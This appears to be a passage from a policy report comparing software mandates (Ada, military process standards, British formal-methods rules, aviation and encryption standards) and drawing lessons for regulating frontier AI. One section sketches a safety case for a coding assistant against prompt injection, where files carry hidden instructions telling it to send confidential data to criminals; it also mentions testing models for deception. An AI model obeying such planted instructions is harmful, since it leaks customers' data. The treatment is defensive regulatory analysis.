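Even the studies favourable to Ada ranked the choice of language well below other factors. Zeigler placed it below design, testing, and the skill of programmers and managers. NASA found that several factors mattered more, including code reading, in which colleagues examine a program line by line. The mandate therefore required something that probably helped, but less than other things the department could have worked on.

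Much of this uncertainty was avoidable. GAO's *Programming Language* (1989) reviewed 100 Ada projects and found that 87 percent were still at the planning or development stage. The department had incomplete records of its Ada projects and had designed none of them to measure long-term savings. By then it had spent about $201 million on the language through three organisations. Seven years later, the committee found plenty of data on Ada but nothing comparable on the department's experience with C or C++.

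### Late compilers and a small market

Good Ada compilers did not appear until several years after the language did. The early ones were slow, unreliable and expensive, and they put off some of the first users. The 1983 policy required contractors to start using validated compilers in 1984, but Verdix, a company that specialised in Ada, did not begin writing its own product in the language until 1986. When a new microprocessor came out, a C compiler was usually ready first and an Ada compiler was often last.

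Commercial components caused a similar delay. Suppliers of database or networking software normally provided an interface for C programs. The National Research Council found that an Ada version could arrive months or years later and often cost more. A contractor could build the interface itself, but then had to update it whenever the supplier changed the product.

The validation rule sometimes worked against Ada too. Robert Eachus, an Ada specialist, explained how in a newsgroup discussion that Harbaugh (1997) started with *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*. If a computer had an Ada compiler without current validation, a project could not use it, but would also struggle to get a waiver for another language because an Ada compiler existed.

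The department had hoped commercial programmers would adopt the language and the market would then pay for better tools. By one estimate, Ada accounted for 2 percent of all US computer applications. About 90,000 of the country's 1.92 million professional programmers used it. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, fewer than 3 percent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23 percent each for C and C++. Only 6 of the 53 leading university computer science departments taught it. Engineers who specialised in Ada therefore had fewer jobs to move to, and contractors had to train most of their recruits.

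The department caused some of this itself. It had aimed its Ada tools at military organisations and contractors, and export controls restricted the tools for a time, so outsiders struggled to get a compiler or training. But the commercial software market was also growing so fast in the 1980s and 1990s that the department's share was bound to shrink.

By 1996 Ada had a good free compiler, its other compilers were about as good as those for rival languages, and the number of institutions teaching it had risen by 47 percent in under three years. The department repealed the requirement just as some of the early complaints were becoming out of date.

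### Waivers that few projects requested

In the mid-1990s about a third of the department's high-level mission-critical code was in Ada, and 37 percent was in other approved languages. Another 22 percent was in C, which had never been on the approved list.

Since 1992, however, the military services had granted only 31 waivers: 14 each by the Navy and the Air Force and 3 by the Army. They approved most requests, so few projects can have applied. The committee concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process. The figures do not establish how many did, because some of the code was older than the mandate and some was exempt. But C's large share is hard to explain without widespread evasion.

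The committee gave several reasons why managers avoided asking:

- Requests went to very senior officials, either an assistant secretary of defense or the head of acquisition for a military service. Many managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them.
- The review was separate from the project's other major decisions, so a manager had to settle the language before knowing which design or commercial components would work best.
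- Policy encouraged managers to treat a whole system as one unit. A project might need new flight software, a simulator based on existing C code and a test facility in several languages. Its manager faced a choice between writing all three in Ada and seeking a waiver for all three.
- The officials who granted waivers lacked the expertise to judge the number of requests that full compliance would have produced.

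Fear of the process also led some managers to use Ada where it was a bad choice. Some projects rejected good tools for building graphical interfaces only because the tools were not written in Ada or did not generate it. The opposite could also happen. Robert Dewar, whose company sold an Ada compiler, told the newsgroup about a team that wanted to keep using Ada but was looking for a way to translate its code into C++ because the general in charge insisted on C++.

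The rules also differed between the services. GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) found that every service applied the requirement to its weapons, but only the Army and the Air Force extended it to information systems. The services also interpreted the waiver policy inconsistently. NIST had loosened its waiver rules when agencies resisted, but the Department of Defense kept a demanding procedure and did little when projects bypassed it.

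### Support money that ran out

The department spent $10 million on support for Ada in the 1994 fiscal year and planned to spend almost nothing by 1998. The agency responsible for the language reasoned that Ada was mature and that commercial firms would maintain it. The committee disagreed, because Ada's vendors depended on the department's business. The committee also noted that the department's older languages, such as the Air Force's JOVIAL, had little support beyond what individual projects paid for.

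The plan was inconsistent with the policy because the department still required its contractors to use Ada while it was withdrawing the money that kept Ada's compilers, interfaces and training up to date. Uncertainty about the department's intentions was already making it harder for vendors to raise capital.

### What the committee proposed

The committee recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management, and dropping it for everything else. Finance, logistics and office systems depended on commercial products written in other languages, so requiring Ada there put the department at a disadvantage. Under the National Research Council proposal, a project would have to use Ada only if all of these conditions held:

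- The subsystem was for warfighting.
- The department would direct its maintenance.
- It was critical to the mission or longer than 10,000 lines.
- No ready-made product or more specialised programming tool would do the job better.
- No other language would cost less over the software's life.

Even then, up to 5 percent of the code could be in another language.

The committee would also have replaced the separate waiver process with a review by technical peers, who would look at a project's language together with its design, budget and schedule. Lower-level managers would have approved most exceptions.

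The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members had used Ada successfully, was among those who wanted no requirement at all. It argued that contractors could evaluate languages as they did other technical choices. The committee agreed that many could, but it worried that a bidder could win with cheap, fragile software, because the department bought systems one at a time, judged bids mainly on development cost, and lacked staff with the expertise to reject such software.

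The remaining recommendation was to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or drop the requirement entirely. In the National Research Council's budget, $8 million of this would have paid for tools for critical warfighting software, $1.5 million for university courses, and $1 million for collecting data on languages, costs and defects.

The committee justified the total with a simple calculation. The department had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons. If it changed 8 percent of them each year at $40 a line, maintenance would cost $160 million. Better tools would cut that by 8 percent and more experienced programmers by another 8 percent:

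$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ $135 million

The saving of about $25 million would exceed the $15 million spent. The committee chose cautious values for the amount and price of the work. But the two 8 percent reductions came from general models of software costs, and they depend on the money producing better tools and keeping skilled people in the field.

### Paige ends the requirement

In his first public response, reported in Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* in 1996, Paige welcomed the advice but said the department would have to define "warfighting systems" better. According to an email that Harbaugh posted but could not confirm was genuine, Paige told colleagues in February 1997 that he would accept every recommendation except the mandate for weapons. He wanted to remove the "lone contentious point of resentment" from the software process. He expected the new engineering reviews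 to produce good choices without a required language, and said he would support the $15 million.

Paige (1997) formally replaced the requirement with "an engineering approach to selection of the language" in a memo of 29 April, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*. Projects still had to consider Ada, but no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. Kempe (1997), in *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD*, listed the factors projects were expected to weigh, including safety, security, long-term maintenance and the use of commercial products.

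Several people who made their living from Ada thought ending the mandate might help the language. Dewar argued that even a narrow mandate caused resentment and implied that Ada was suitable only for weapons. He preferred a policy in which the department favoured hardware and software suppliers that supported Ada. Dave Wood, a product manager at another Ada vendor, proposed giving contractors who offered Ada an advantage of perhaps 20 percent when the department compared bids. He reasoned that if the government believed Ada saved money in the long run, it should be willing to pay for it at the start.

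The department did not keep up its financial support for Ada. Its fiscal 1998 budget included no money for the Ada Joint Program Office, and Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the office, which cost about $4 million a year, would close in late September 1998. The Senate Armed Services Committee had pointed out that the department's own review recommended $15 million. A trade association of Ada vendors took over compiler validation, but John Hamilton, a former head of the office, doubted that vendors could settle the harder validation disputes. Anthony Valletta, who was acting in Paige's old post, replied to critics that Ada was a commercial success and no longer needed government projects to survive.

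Ken Garlington, who worked for a maker of fighter aircraft, had predicted in the newsgroup that the repeal would look good whatever its real effects. He expected that development would become cheaper and that nobody would be able to put a figure on the maintenance the department was neglecting. Comparing defects before and after 1997 could have tested this, but would have required the data that the committee had urged the department to collect.

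### Memory-safe languages

The US government has since taken up the problem again, this time through recommendations instead of a mandate. Many security flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory that it should not, such as the eleventh item in a ten-item list. Languages that prevent most such errors are called memory-safe. In 2022 the National Security Agency advised organisations to move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible, and later added Ada to its examples. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners urged software makers to publish plans for making the change. In a 2024 report, the White House made a similar appeal to the whole industry.

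These documents give advice and let the developer choose among several languages. They also allow for existing code, which a company may need many years to replace. This avoids the resentment that Paige complained about and the need for a waiver office. But a supplier can ignore the advice, as many projects ignored the Ada mandate, without having to hide it.

### What this reading recommends for AI

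The committee was writing about weapons software, but its criticisms translate fairly directly into advice for a government that wants to require an alignment technique or an evaluation.

Before it mandates a practice, the government should make sure developers have the tools to comply. A law could, for example, require every developer of a frontier model to test it for deception before anyone had built a reliable test or trained enough people to run it. Companies would then meet the deadline with poor tests, much as early Ada projects had to use poor compilers. Paying for good test software would help, but the funding would have to last as long as the rule, because models change and old tests stop working.

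The requirement should cover only the cases where the evidence for the technique is strongest. The committee did this by separating weapon control from payroll, but Paige still found the boundary unclear. Drawing a boundary is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same model may help one customer write emails and another run laboratory equipment. A rule could apply to particular uses or to models above a capability threshold, but either boundary would need regular revision.

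Exceptions should be easy to request and should go to people who can judge them. A company that has found a better method than the one in the rule should be able to present its evidence to technical reviewers as part of its overall safety plan, without petitioning a minister. The regulator should be suspicious if hardly anyone applies. The 31 Ada waivers could have looked like good compliance to anyone who didn't compare them with the amount of C in use.

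Finally, the regulator should collect data from the start, including from developers that use other methods. Otherwise, after ten years it may be in the committee's position, with plenty of reports about the required technique but no fair way to compare it with others.

Whether a government would do these things is the main point of dispute with Choi. NIST was also short of money and staff, so the Ada office's difficulties may have been typical of government. In 1987 the Defense Science Board warned the department not to expect to solve its shortage of skilled software people, and to plan how to live with it. A proposal that depends on expert reviewers and steady funding needs a reason to expect a new AI regulator to do better. One possible reason is that a regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers would need far fewer reviewers than a department with thousands of software projects.

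Better management would not have saved the original mandate. The committee thought that preferring Ada had some merit in 1987, when the department had most of its software custom-built. By 1996 commercial products had made Ada the wrong choice for much of the department's work. With a well-run waiver process, officials would have seen this earlier, as more projects asked for exceptions, and could have narrowed the rule before contractors got used to ignoring it.

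## The case for requiring evidence of safety and leaving the technique open

Even if officials had narrowed the Ada mandate sooner, they would still have been choosing a programming language for their contractors. A government can instead state the result it wants, or ask the supplier to show that a product is safe, and let the supplier choose the method. Supporters argue that developers know their own products better than officials do, and that a required result goes out of date more slowly than a required technique. The US military, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the aviation industry have all adopted some form of this approach, though none has done entirely without detailed technical requirements.

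### Military process standards in the United States

A task force led by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, reviewed the Department of Defense's software rules. The Defense Science Board (1987) judged that DOD-STD-2167 and a related directive reflected the best thinking of 1975, including the waterfall process. Engineers had since learned that the hardest part of building software was deciding what it should do. Good teams built an early prototype, let users try it, and revised the specification as they learned what each feature would cost. The board thought the directive essentially forbade this approach.

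Brooks made the same point in an essay that year. The National Academies' *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) quotes him as calling it "fundamentally wrong" to assume that a buyer can specify a satisfactory system in advance. The board wanted a "radical overhaul" of DOD-STD-2167 and warned that the draft revision, DOD-STD-2167A, did not go nearly far enough. The department issued the revision in February 1988, five months after the board's report.

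However, the board supported some mandates. It wanted the directive to require early prototyping, and it urged the department to enforce the Ada policy. It objected to the department making an outdated method compulsory. This objection supports Choi's point about slow standards at least as well as it supports leaving the technique open.

The department replaced DOD-STD-2167A with MIL-STD-498 in December 1994. According to the foreword of the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Documentation* (1994), the new standard was better suited to building software in increments. A Department of Defense press release announced that MIL-STD-498 would eliminate three military standards and 30 descriptions of documents that contractors had to deliver. The department approved MIL-STD-498 only as an interim measure, until a commercial standard was ready. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-498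 (Notice 1), Military Standard, Software Development and Documentation* (1998) records that it was cancelled in May 1998 in favour of IEEE/EIA 12207, a standard from private engineering bodies.

The plan to replace it followed from a memo that William Perry, the secretary of defense, signed on 29 June 1994. In the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), Perry told officials to specify the performance they needed, or to use a non-government standard if that was impractical. They could cite a military specification only as a "last resort", and only with a waiver. Under the Ada mandate, by contrast, managers had needed a waiver to avoid the required technique.

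A performance specification works like a performance-based rule. For a truck, it might require the engine to start at minus 30 degrees and describe the cold-weather test. A detail specification, as the Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* calls it, would name the battery and the wiring. According to the guide, the department had officially preferred performance terms since 1952. Officials still accumulated detailed specifications for four decades, and Perry then made them harder to use.

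Perry mainly wanted the military to have access to commercial technology, which was advancing faster than its own. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the department was trying to eliminate more than 30,000 specifications and expected to save nearly $1 billion a year. The reform went less far than many people believe. Perry let the director of naval nuclear propulsion continue choosing the specifications for ships' reactors, and the department kept thousands of detail specifications. It dropped the waiver rule in March 2005 because officials had become used to writing requirements in performance terms.

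Perry also told the services to reduce direct oversight by accepting process controls and private standards in place of some testing and inspection, which worked against the rest of the memo. A buyer that stops telling suppliers how to work relies mainly on its own tests for protection, so cutting back those tests at the same time is risky.

Software for military satellites later went back to a detailed process standard. The first version of the Space and Missile Systems Center standard dates from July 2004 and was based on MIL-STD-498, according to its change log. A presentation from the Ground System Architectures Workshop, GSAW (2019), says the standard added explicit requirements for high-assurance processes, and that the centre and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, applied it to new contracts. A satellite's buyer can test it only partly on the ground and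 can rarely repair it in orbit, so a performance specification gives less protection than it does for a truck. A regulator of frontier models would have the same difficulty with any failure it could not safely reproduce in a test.

### Britain's requirement for mathematical proof

Britain's Ministry of Defence began with a very demanding rule. Its draft Defence Standard 00-55, released in May 1989, made formal methods compulsory for safety-critical software. The minister Tim Sainsbury had told Parliament the month before that the ministry preferred international standards but had found no adequate one for safety-related software (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 April 1989 vol 151 cc683-4W*, 1989).

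Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft (Jones and Thomas, 2020, *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*). The main objection was that the technology of the time could not support so much formality (King, Hammond and colleagues, *The Value of Verification*). In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (2004), Amey remembers industry representatives queuing at the launch to explain that the standard would not work, without suggesting another way to improve software. Amey blames a "guru effect", in which managers took advice from a few star programmers whose status the new methods threatened. This account is not neutral, because Amey worked for Praxis Critical Systems, whose business relied on formal methods.

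The ministry issued the interim standard in April 1991 and applied it to SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. Praxis wrote the software and believed the project was the first to be completed under the 1991 rules. Its engineers described the required behaviour in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved, for example, that the system would raise an alarm whenever sensor readings exceeded the limits for a landing. They wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada whose tools generate statements that must be true if the code is correct. The tools proved 6,800 of the roughly 9,000 statements automatically, and the engineers dealt with nearly all the others.

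King and colleagues recorded how many faults each activity found and how much of the project's 19 person-years it took.

| Activity | Share of effort | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on the specification | 2.5% | 16% |
| Proof on the code | 4% | 5.5% |
| Testing of separate components | 25% | 16% |
| Validation testing of the whole system | 9.5% | 21.5% |

Proof on the specification found ten times as many faults as component testing for the same effort. But the proof came first, when there were more faults left to find, and King and colleagues had not yet analysed how serious the faults were. Component tests also found errors in two critical calculations where the proof tools could not reason about rounding. Acceptance tests revealed problems outside the mathematical model. Amey gives the example of a requirement that the system keep working while someone removed and replaced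 a circuit board. Three of the four researchers on the study worked for Praxis. Even so, the project is good evidence against the claim that nobody could follow the standard.

The ministry kept the requirement for formal methods in the full version of 00-55, issued in August 1997. It changed its approach in a revision of the companion standard, *Def Stan 00-56* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), dated 17 December 2004. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (2005), the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005.

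Hamilton attributes the change to a need for flexibility, especially for systems that include commercial off-the-shelf components. A supplier can hardly prove a purchased operating system correct if its maker never wrote a mathematical specification and will not release the source code. So the ministry's known reason for dropping compulsory proof was that it did not fit the products suppliers wanted to use, and SHOLIS had not discredited the method.

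The Ministry of Defence had expected 00-56 to tell suppliers how to develop safety-related software, but according to Jolliffe several attempts to write that guidance failed. The ministry eventually revived 00-55 because it wanted clarity and consistency when it bought software. Jones and Thomas note that its third issue recommended civil standards, including the one for aircraft software. The safety case also survived, and after consulting industry the ministry kept the goal-based approach in the sixth issue of 00-56. The eighth issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, dates from 2023. Suppliers who have to argue from scratch that a product is safe want to know which arguments officials will accept, and a regulator that refuses to prescribe anything is likely to face the same demand.

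AI now writes very large computer-checked proofs, so cost may soon be a weaker objection to proof, and a method that an industry rejects as too expensive can become practical. But part of the benefit of proof on SHOLIS came from engineers having to understand the specification well enough to prove things about it, and noticing that it did not describe what they wanted. Automated proof would not necessarily give engineers that understanding.

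### Aircraft software

Some results cannot be checked by testing the finished product. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard that Jones and Thomas discuss, the most critical control functions may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. One copy of the system would have to run for more than 11,000 years to accumulate that many hours. The standard therefore recommends formal methods at this level, and Jones and Thomas report that large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make these methods compulsory.

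Aviation regulators assess software against a list of objectives. The list is in DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by RTCA, a US organisation in which companies and regulators agree on aviation standards. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. Software at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its detailed requirements. The developer proposes at the start how it will meet them, and may use an alternative method if it can show the certifying authority that the method satisfies the objective. A supplement on formal methods explains how mathematical proof can replace some tests.

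At Level A the standard still demands one specific measure of testing, called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a cockpit warning should sound when the system is switched on and the aircraft is either too low or too fast. The developer has to show that each of these conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes four tests:

| Test | Switched on | Too low | Too fast | Warning should sound |
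|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the switch, tests 1 and 3 only in altitude, and tests 3 and 4 only in speed. At Level B, a developer needs only one test in which the warning sounds and one in which it does not, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If a programmer had reversed the speed condition, so that a slow aircraft set off the warning, both of those tests would still pass, but test 3 would fail. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

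An inspector can check this criterion without judging the quality of anyone's argument. But it measures only how thoroughly the tests exercise the existing code, so it cannot reveal a condition that the programmer left out. DO-178C therefore combines it with open objectives about requirements and design.

The fixed criterion can also encourage developers to adopt better techniques voluntarily. Under an earlier version of the aviation standard, Lockheed wrote the mission computer software for its C130J transport aircraft in SPARK, with a mathematically precise specification. Amey reports that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed expected, because the software needed much less of the expensive testing and retesting that Level A normally requires. No rule required Lockheed to use SPARK, but the high cost of the compulsory testing made it worth using. The figures come from the company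 that sold SPARK, so the exact saving is less certain than the incentive.

### A miniature safety case for a frontier model

Suppose a company wants to sell a coding assistant, built on a frontier model, that works inside its customers' computer systems. Criminals may hide instructions in files that the assistant reads, telling it to send them confidential data. A regulator sets a target of at most one such leak per million tasks and asks the company for a safety case. The company could argue as follows:

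1. Hidden hostile instructions will appear in at most one task in 1,000. The evidence is a sample of tasks from the company's previous assistant.
2. The new assistant will obey at most one hostile instruction in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 simulated attacks, none of which worked.
3. The rate of leaks will therefore be at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

If the assistant obeyed one hostile instruction in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent attempts would all fail would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

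A good reviewer would question the assumptions before checking the arithmetic. The simulated attacks may not resemble what criminals try once they have had time to study the released product. The sample in the first step leaves out any attack that nobody noticed. The company could respond by adding a filter that stops confidential files from leaving the customer's network, and testing that filter separately. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a similar requirement for diverse evidence in the British defence standard. With diverse evidence, a mistake in one kind is less likely to ruin the whole argument.

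The regulator might approve the assistant for six months, on condition that the company reports when attacks rise above one task in 1,000 and submits a new case whenever it changes the model. Another company could meet the same target by cutting its assistant off from the internet, and its argument would then rest mainly on tests of the network. The regulator would not have to rewrite the rule for either company.

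This example is easy because people can agree on what counts as a leak. If the company instead claimed that a model will not deceive its developers, it would have to define deception and find a way to detect cases the model had concealed.

### Proposals for frontier AI

Marie Buhl and colleagues argued for this approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They said developers could use safety cases to govern themselves and governments could require them, as regulators already do in industries such as nuclear power. They also thought the field had work to do before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

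*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes that governments begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build up their own expertise. The rules would probably become more specific as regulators learned which practices worked. On this view, leaving the technique open suits an immature field, and governments should expect to prescribe more later.

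Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules because AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compare such rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while somebody holds the handle. Managers and regulators therefore have to keep watching how a company handles its AI risks after it has written its plan.

All three proposals depend on regulators who can judge evidence. Regulators who prescribe a technique need to understand the technology when they choose it, but reviewing safety cases requires them to understand each one. Ada's waiver office lacked enough experts even to review choices of programming language, which is an easier task. AI regulators would have only a few frontier developers to review, but each safety case would be much harder to assess than a request to use C.

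An AI regulator should also ask to see the outline of a safety case before a company trains its model, when the company can still change what it records and tests. Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of software for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor before the nuclear regulator decided that the software needed mathematical verification. Jones and Thomas report that the verification lasted from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. In its own review, the operator attributed much of the cost to translating the written specifications into mathematical form by hand. A developer that plans its evidence from the start can avoid this kind of expense.

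### The paperwork objection

The most serious criticism of open requirements is that firms can satisfy them with documents alone. Choi quotes the legal scholar David Thaw, who observes that regulators judge information security by whether firms follow certain practices, not by whether the practices work. This is partly because success means attacks that did not happen, which are hard to count. The testing plans under FIPS 101 had the same weakness, and so do NIST's recent voluntary frameworks.

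A safety case requires more than a plan, but it can fail in the same way. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Much of this work predated the ministry's switch to goal-based rules, so the accident is not evidence against the 2004 standard. It does show that a long document, an experienced manufacturer and an outside adviser are not enough if nobody involved expects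 to find a problem.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operated the equipment. Harlan Mills, who ran a programme to improve software development at IBM, had applied a similar idea to code. As Jones and Thomas recall it, a standard in one IBM division required programmers to explain next to each loop, a block of repeated instructions, why it would achieve its aim. The standard gave an example but did not impose a format. A colleague could check such an explanation in a few minutes, but a safety case that runs to hundreds of pages is much harder to check.

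Reviewers have to do the checking, however, and the SHOLIS record is not reassuring. A separate team at Praxis reviewed a sample of the proofs on the specification, but the customer inspected none, even though the ministry's own standard required the proofs.

Open rules can also discourage firms from offering their best evidence. Thomas attended a meeting at which Britain's air traffic control company discussed buying a new system with mathematical proofs of its code. Someone objected that if the regulator received such strong evidence once, it might always expect it. The company bought the system anyway. An AI developer with an unusually good test might withhold its results for the same reason, especially if its competitors had nothing comparable to submit.

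### The secure-software attestation

The US government recently tried a much lighter requirement for evidence. From 2022, federal agencies had to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices drawn from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The practices were broad, so two firms could truthfully attest to the same one while doing quite different things.

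The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, OMB's new memo, M-26-05, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also complained that the process kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must now set their own policies based on their risks. They may still use the attestation form and NIST's framework, or write contracts that require a list of a product's software components.

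Steven Lipner, who wrote the history of the Orange Book, disputed complaints that the attestation was burdensome on behalf of SAFECode, an industry association for software security. He did not find it "especially burdensome", since a firm with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework already and only had to say so. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the framework's practices. It also valued having one statement valid across the government, and warned that separate demands from each agency would take time that vendors could spend making software more secure.

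The reply is convincing about mature firms, but they need a mandate least. It does not establish what the rule cost smaller or less organised suppliers, or how much it improved their security. SAFECode offered no comparison of security flaws before and after firms signed, and the word "unproven" suggests that OMB had no such comparison either. The government could have collected these figures from the start, as the Ada committee had urged the Department of Defense to do.

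The attestation took little work partly because a producer only had to assert that it followed the practices, without submitting an argument, test results or a description of its process. Its failure therefore counts more strongly against asking firms for a signature than against asking them for a safety case. But safety cases are politically vulnerable too, because officials who could call a signed statement burdensome could say the same of a detailed argument backed by thousands of tests, unless the regulator had figures showing that the work prevented harm.

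## The case for prescribing narrow techniques that can be tested: encryption standards

A regulator does not have to judge long safety arguments if the technique it requires is simple enough for a laboratory to check. Encryption is the main example. The US government has told its agencies which encryption methods to use since 1977, and most of the federal computing standards still in force are cryptographic. Its first encryption standard spread far beyond government, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world.

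### Why encryption is easier to standardise

Choi attributes the difference to the narrowness of the task. An encryption algorithm takes a message and a key (a secret string of ones and zeros) and produces scrambled text that only someone with the right key can read. A standard can define this operation completely, but nobody has managed to define "good documentation" or "adequate testing" that way.

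Experts can also measure an algorithm's strength in binary digits, or bits. If an attacker's only option is to try every key, each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and a machine that tried a trillion keys a second could try them all in 20 hours. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 10 billion billion years. Cryptographers measure shortcuts on the same scale. If somebody finds a way to break a 128-bit cipher in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, its strength falls to 100 bits.

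The figure reflects only known attacks. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no undiscovered shortcut. But cryptographers agree on what would count as a better attack, so they can rank competing designs and decide when to retire an old one.

### How a laboratory checks a product

NIST's validation service for COBOL compilers was an early version of this check. It ran test programs whose correct results followed from the language standard. Suppose a program multiplies $10.25 by 1.5 and rounds to the nearest cent. The answer is $15.38, so a compiler that dropped the last digit and gave $15.37 would fail. NIST published a quarterly list of the products that had passed, so agencies did not have to run the tests themselves. The tests were expensive to write and often appeared later than the standards they supported.

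Laboratories test encryption products in a similar way, by giving the product a set of keys and messages and comparing its output with the answers the standard requires. Each combination of key and message has one right answer, and a small programming error usually makes the output completely different. A few thousand comparisons can therefore give more assurance about a cipher, which repeats the same short series of operations, than about a compiler, which has to handle any program someone might write.

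A product can encrypt messages correctly and still be insecure, for example if it leaves the key in a file that anyone can open. A separate federal standard, FIPS 140, therefore covers the rest of the product, including how it stores and handles keys.

### Four standards that people trusted to different degrees

Narrowness doesn't fully explain why encryption standards succeeded, because the government has also backed narrow, testable methods that failed. The four best-known cases differ mainly in how officials chose the method and how much of it outsiders could examine.

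| Method | How officials chose it | What outsiders could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Encryption Standard (DES), 1977 | Public call for designs, then a review with the National Security Agency (NSA) | The algorithm, but not all the reasons for its design | Wide use until 1998 |
| Clipper chip, 1994 | The NSA designed it | Very little, because the algorithm was secret | Almost no private use |
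| Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), 2001 | Open competition without an NSA entry | The algorithm, its rivals and the arguments for each | Wide use, still in force |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | NIST approved a method that the NSA supported | The algorithm, but not the origin of its constants | NIST advised against it in 2013 and later rescinded its approval |

NIST asked the public for designs in 1973 and 1974 and received one candidate, from a researcher at IBM. It reviewed the design with the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence and also protects the government's communications. Critics suspected the NSA of weakening the algorithm, and historical records later supported them by showing that it had pressed for a shorter key. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 56-bit key. But the algorithm was public, so cryptographers could spend two decades looking for flaws. Computers eventually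 became fast enough to defeat the short key.

The NSA blocked stronger federal standards during much of that time and then supplied its own method, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls and data while the government held keys that could unlock them. Route Fifty's *NIST retires security standards* traces the chip's secret algorithm to work the NSA began in 1985. Of the 320 public comments on the proposal, 318 opposed it. According to Choi, NIST had privately wanted the method that industry favoured, but the NSA overruled it. NIST dismissed the objections because the standard was voluntary. Private buyers then declined to use it, but the standard formally remained in place until 2015, about two decades later.

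Clipper was therefore never a mandate on industry, and its failure does not show what would have happened if the government had forced companies to use it. It does show that a standard can fail even when its task is narrow and a laboratory can test it. A laboratory could confirm that a chip ran the secret algorithm correctly, but companies objected to what the algorithm was for.

NIST changed its approach when it needed a replacement for DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs, and it accepted fifteen. The competitors and other researchers then publicly tried to break them. The NSA decided not to enter, partly because its entry could have made the contest look like a sham. Two Belgian cryptographers designed the winner, which became AES. Choi cites an estimate that AES has brought $250 billion in economic benefits, although many organisations would presumably have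 used some other cipher without it.

Open competition helped politically, and it also produced better evidence that the winning design was secure. Each team had a reason to look for faults in its rivals' designs, so the winner had already survived attacks by skilled people who wanted it to lose. Buyers did not have to trust the private judgement of NIST or the NSA.

A laboratory test can miss a backdoor in the standard itself, as the Dual_EC_DRBG case shows. This algorithm used two published constants to generate the unpredictable numbers that products need to create keys. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number, an attacker who saw a short stretch of output could predict what came next, including future keys. A product with this backdoor would pass a conformance test because it would match the specification exactly.

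Commentators had publicly raised suspicions about the algorithm by 2007. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, supported those suspicions, and NIST immediately told people to stop using the algorithm. Some observers whom Choi cites credit this response with preserving NIST's good relations with cryptographers. Others blame NIST for ignoring earlier warnings, and the six-year delay supports their criticism.

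Choi argues that NIST's reputation and its power to set federal purchasing rules cannot explain the success of its encryption standards, because it had both when its other software standards failed. That is convincing, but a narrow mathematical task does not guarantee success either. Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG had that advantage, and people abandoned them because they did not trust the government's choice.

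### A suspicion that lasted 26 years

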